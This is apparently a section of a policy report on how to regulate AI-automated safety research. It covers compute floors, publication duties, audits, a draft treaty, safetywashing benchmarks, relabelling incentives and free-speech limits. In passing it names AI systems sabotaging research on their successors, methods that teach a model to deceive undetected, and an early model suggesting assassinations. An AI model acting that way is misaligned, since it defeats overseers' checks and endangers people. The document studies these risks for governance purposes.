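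### A guaranteed share of computing power

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests some tentative ways to do this within the United States.

One of its main proposals would set two minimums for how each company uses its computing power. At least 70 percent would go to running models for outside customers, so the company would keep earning money. At least 25 percent would go to safety research or be donated to outside safety non-profits. That leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split.

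Safety research would then have at least five times as much compute as capabilities research. In the sample week that Anthropic reported for July, safety research had about a sixteenth as much as the company's other AI research. The proposed floor is a share of all of a company's compute, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its research and development compute only. If research and development took half of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have used about 3 percent of the total, which is less than the 5 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests as a starting point.

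However, extra compute would not remove a review delay. A safety team with more chips can run more studies at once, but in the earlier example the twenty studies that depend on one another would still spend eighty weeks waiting for a panel.

### Publishing instead of judging

A required minimum share for safety research gives companies a reason to label capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell the two apart, because companies know more about their own projects and most research is probably a mix of both. It therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors would mostly check that the work had been published and would not have to judge its purpose.

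Suppose a company discovers the coding method from the opening example using its capabilities share. It could keep the method secret and pull ahead of its rivals. If it used its safety share instead, it would pay for all the compute and its rivals would get the method free.

Publication removes the advantage over rivals, but the company still has some motive to relabel capabilities research as safety research. It has to spend the safety share of its compute on something it will publish, so it gives up little by spending it on relabelled work. It might prefer a published coding method that helps sell its product to a published honesty method that doesn't. The AI Futures Project allows for some of this in its projections by assuming that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective capabilities effort.

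Openness also makes the research less relevant. A company that must publish its experiments may keep its newest training code and algorithms out of them, and a method that works on older or simpler systems may not work on the company's current ones. For example, the best method from Anthropic's agents gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. If researchers could test only in public, a company might not discover such a failure until it tried to use the method.

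The proposed compromise starts with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could leave out some code with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case, and the auditors would make sure that any capabilities progress was still disclosed. If this produced safety progress without much capabilities progress, the government would raise the floor to about 25 percent.

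The appeals would bring back a small review queue, since auditors would have to judge what counts as capabilities progress in each contested case. But most work would never reach them. The AI Futures Project also considers a competing design in which companies keep the research private, and auditors verify that it was safety research and estimate how much it helped capabilities. That would keep the experiments relevant but require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

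A duty to publish safety results conflicts with a requirement to get approval first, because a company subject to both would have to publish its results and also wait for permission. A regulator that wanted both openness and outside scrutiny could have reviewers examine the results after publication.

### Research with older models

Another proposal from the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it, and AI systems would take longer to become able to sabotage the research that produces their successors. The group projects that, compared with the compute floors, this rule would allow faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

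Safety teams would have to use the older models too. If effective compute doubles every 3.7 months, as Lermen's figures imply, it grows more than fivefold in nine months. Safety researchers would be studying the newest model using agents built on much weaker ones.

An exemption would solve this problem, but the AI Futures Project is unsure about granting one. It would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. One option is to require each company to publish the share of its compute set aside for safety research, and to ban safety research on the rest. Taken literally, the ban would stop a company from privately using spare capabilities compute to fix a dishonest model, which seems a serious drawback even if the boundary is clear.

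The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term regime would regulate risk directly, so regulators would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month. A company could do any research that kept it under the limit, and safer methods would give it room to advance. The group concedes that assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure, and that the limit might not reward safety research that is useful only in the long run.

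### Danger thresholds and a draft treaty

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes leaving most research alone until it becomes dangerous. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and compute to other work. It could move them to making further automation safer, by improving models or society's defences, or to serving customers and building new applications. Safety research would therefore gain resources only if the company chose it over commercial work.

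The Institute for Progress also lists five criteria for near-term policies. Two of them are that policies should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and that they should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Requiring approval for all AI-generated safety research would probably fail both. A company that devoted a quarter of its research to safety would have that quarter under review, while a rival that devoted 2 percent would be barely affected.

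*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI progress until it is safe to continue. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

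The draft treaty's article on research restricts only work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. A technical body would classify such work as either banned or controlled, and governments would monitor controlled work. The article does not mention safety research, so a study of how to detect deception would normally be free to proceed. Elsewhere, the draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, and these exceptions could allow training runs above the usual limit.

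The draft classifies research by its effect, while this report classifies it by purpose. Under the draft, a new training method that made models both more honest and much cheaper to train could be restricted even if its inventors cared only about honesty. Safety researchers might also have to wait for approval, because runs above 10²² calculations could use only techniques on an approved list, which would not include a newly invented honesty method. Small experiments would be exempt. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations, so a half-hour run like those in the AAR study would, on the same chips, be about 350 times below the threshold.

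Because the treaty would halt most capabilities research, these waits would not put safety research further behind. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, and they doubt that AI agents could safely do the work during a short pause. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty.

### Auditing a sample of everything

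Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which researchers must explain their work to auditors. These audits do not require a definition of safety research, because auditors can pick any contribution and a failed audit pauses both safety and capabilities work.

The number of audits needed depends on how often contributions would fail. If a quarter would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, since the chance that all 17 miss is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1 percent. For the same chance, auditors would need 44 audits at a 10 percent failure rate and 90 at 5 percent. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which may be wrong if one badly run team produces most of them.

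These numbers barely change when agents produce more research. Seventeen audits work as well for 10,000 contributions as for 500, whereas a panel that had to approve every contribution would need twenty times the capacity. Seventeen audit meetings of up to ninety minutes each would take up to about 25 hours a quarter, plus the auditors' preparation time.

The audits would miss most individual failures. If 2,500 of those 10,000 contributions would fail, 17 audits would find about four of them. A company can learn from the audits that its researchers no longer understand their work, but the audits would rarely catch the most important false safety result unless auditors deliberately selected it. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors choose some contributions for their importance.

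A result can also be wrong even if the researchers understand it. The auditors would not expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. A team could therefore pass by clearly explaining an honesty method that had only taught the model to deceive in ways the team's tests missed. Audits could replace an approval requirement as a check on careless use of agents, but a company about to rely on a safety result would still need someone to check the result itself.

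### Methods that serve both purposes

Many techniques improve both safety and usefulness. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives several examples. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has taught models to refuse harmful requests and to write better summaries. The inventors of *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a judge, presented it as a safety technique but also described how it could make image classification more accurate. Interpretability research, which might reveal whether a model is deceiving people, also inspired work that lets models handle longer texts.

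Some alignment work can increase risk. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be helpful before training it to be harmless. A tester who used the early version while posing as an anti-AI radical reported that it suggested assassinating leaders in AI. The helpfulness training had made the model better at doing what its users wanted, which many people would call alignment.

Guest and colleagues also warn that researchers who want to advance capabilities may describe their work as alignment to get public funding. This is hard to police because reasonable people can disagree about which purpose a project mainly serves. They suggest asking applicants to explain in detail why a project reduces risk and having critics attack the explanation. They also suggest sometimes sharing findings that help both safety and capabilities only with people who work on safeguards, though they concede that this would make the findings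 harder for others to check and will often be the wrong choice. A developer can therefore have a good reason to withhold a safety finding.

The overlap may matter less than these examples suggest. Guest and colleagues would be surprised if accidental insights from alignment research added much to capabilities progress, because so many people already work on capabilities directly. But a regulator would still struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because a company could plausibly put either label on much of its work.

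### Testing the label with benchmarks

A regulator might try to distinguish safety research from capabilities research by measuring what a method improves. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined the results into one capabilities score per model. That score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capabilities.

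| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, also used in research on supervision | 0.78 |
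| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally across age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, which is lower than TruthfulQA's correlation with general ability. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

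Even within one topic, the choice of metric can change whether research looks like safety or capabilities work. *Calibration* is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. A company could report the root mean square calibration error to make its calibration research look like safety work, or the Brier score to avoid a safety review.

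Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities, and they found that verbal arguments predicted this correlation poorly. But their figures compare different models, and a regulator would need to know what a given method does to a single model. For example, a method might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without improving anything else. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety well. The models in the study are now at least two years old.

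A regulator could instead train a model with and without the new method and compare the safety and capabilities scores. The AAR project ran a similar check for lost capabilities, but its tests were too short to detect small changes. The regulator would need roughly sixteen times as many questions as the project used to detect changes of about 3 points instead of about 12. It would also have to decide how large a capabilities gain turns a safety method into a capabilities method, which no experiment can settle.

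Two years after *Safetywashing* appeared, the AI Futures Project still designed its main safety floor around publication because it expected safety research to be very hard to tell from capabilities research.

### Opposite incentives for the same method

A new method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can help both safety and sales. If only safety research needs approval, the company has a reason to classify the method as capabilities research and use it immediately. If safety research gets a guaranteed share of compute or an exemption from limits, the company has a reason to classify it as safety research. The work is the same in both cases, but its label determines which rules apply, much as labelling a medical project "quality improvement" can decide whether it needs ethics review.

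If safety research needs approval, relabelling it as capabilities research could let a safety method go into use without the review that the rule was meant to guarantee. If safety research is exempt from a rule that slows capabilities research, relabelling capabilities research as safety research could let it go faster than the rule allows.

Relabelling would also distort any measurement of the rule's effects. A company might have 100 projects, of which 10 are clearly safety research, 50 are clearly capabilities research and 40 could be either. If it labels half of the ambiguous ones as safety, it reports 30 safety projects. Once the government requires approval for safety research, the company labels all 40 as capabilities and reports 10. A study that counted labels would find that safety research had fallen by two thirds, although the projects were the same. If the government introduced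 a safety quota instead, the count could rise to 50 with no new safety research.

A regulator could reduce the problem by making each label binding for every purpose. A company that filed the instruction-following method under capabilities could not then count it towards a safety quota or cite it in a safety case. This rule would work best when the company needed the method as evidence that its model was safe. The rule would do little when the company only wanted to use the method, because the company would lose nothing by calling it capabilities research.

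### The constitutional limit on restraining publication

If the US government required approval before publication, the rule would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that rules classifying AI research as secret would be a *classic prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume these bans are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

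Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues note that the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on this doctrine.

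An approval requirement that applied only to safety papers would be especially hard to defend on this test. A false claim that a training method makes models honest could do great harm, but only after a developer believed it and deployed a dangerous model, and other researchers could expose the error before then. Instructions for building a dangerous system would come much closer to an immediate threat, but the requirement would not cover capabilities papers that contained them.

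First Amendment protection is less certain for code and AI-written text. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software, arguing that it stopped him from publishing and teaching his work. A federal court agreed that the software was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights. They think it probably also protects text that a person creates with a language model, because the person is using the model to speak. Protection is less clear when an agent chooses a question, runs the experiments and writes the paper with little human direction. A government might argue that nobody's speech is at stake until a person decides to publish the result.

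Other approval rules would be easier to defend in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for the release of AI models if Congress authorises it and companies can challenge decisions. A reliance gate is closer to licensing than to censorship, because researchers could publish freely while the developer waited for permission to act on their work. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a company could still require its own researchers to get approval before they publish.
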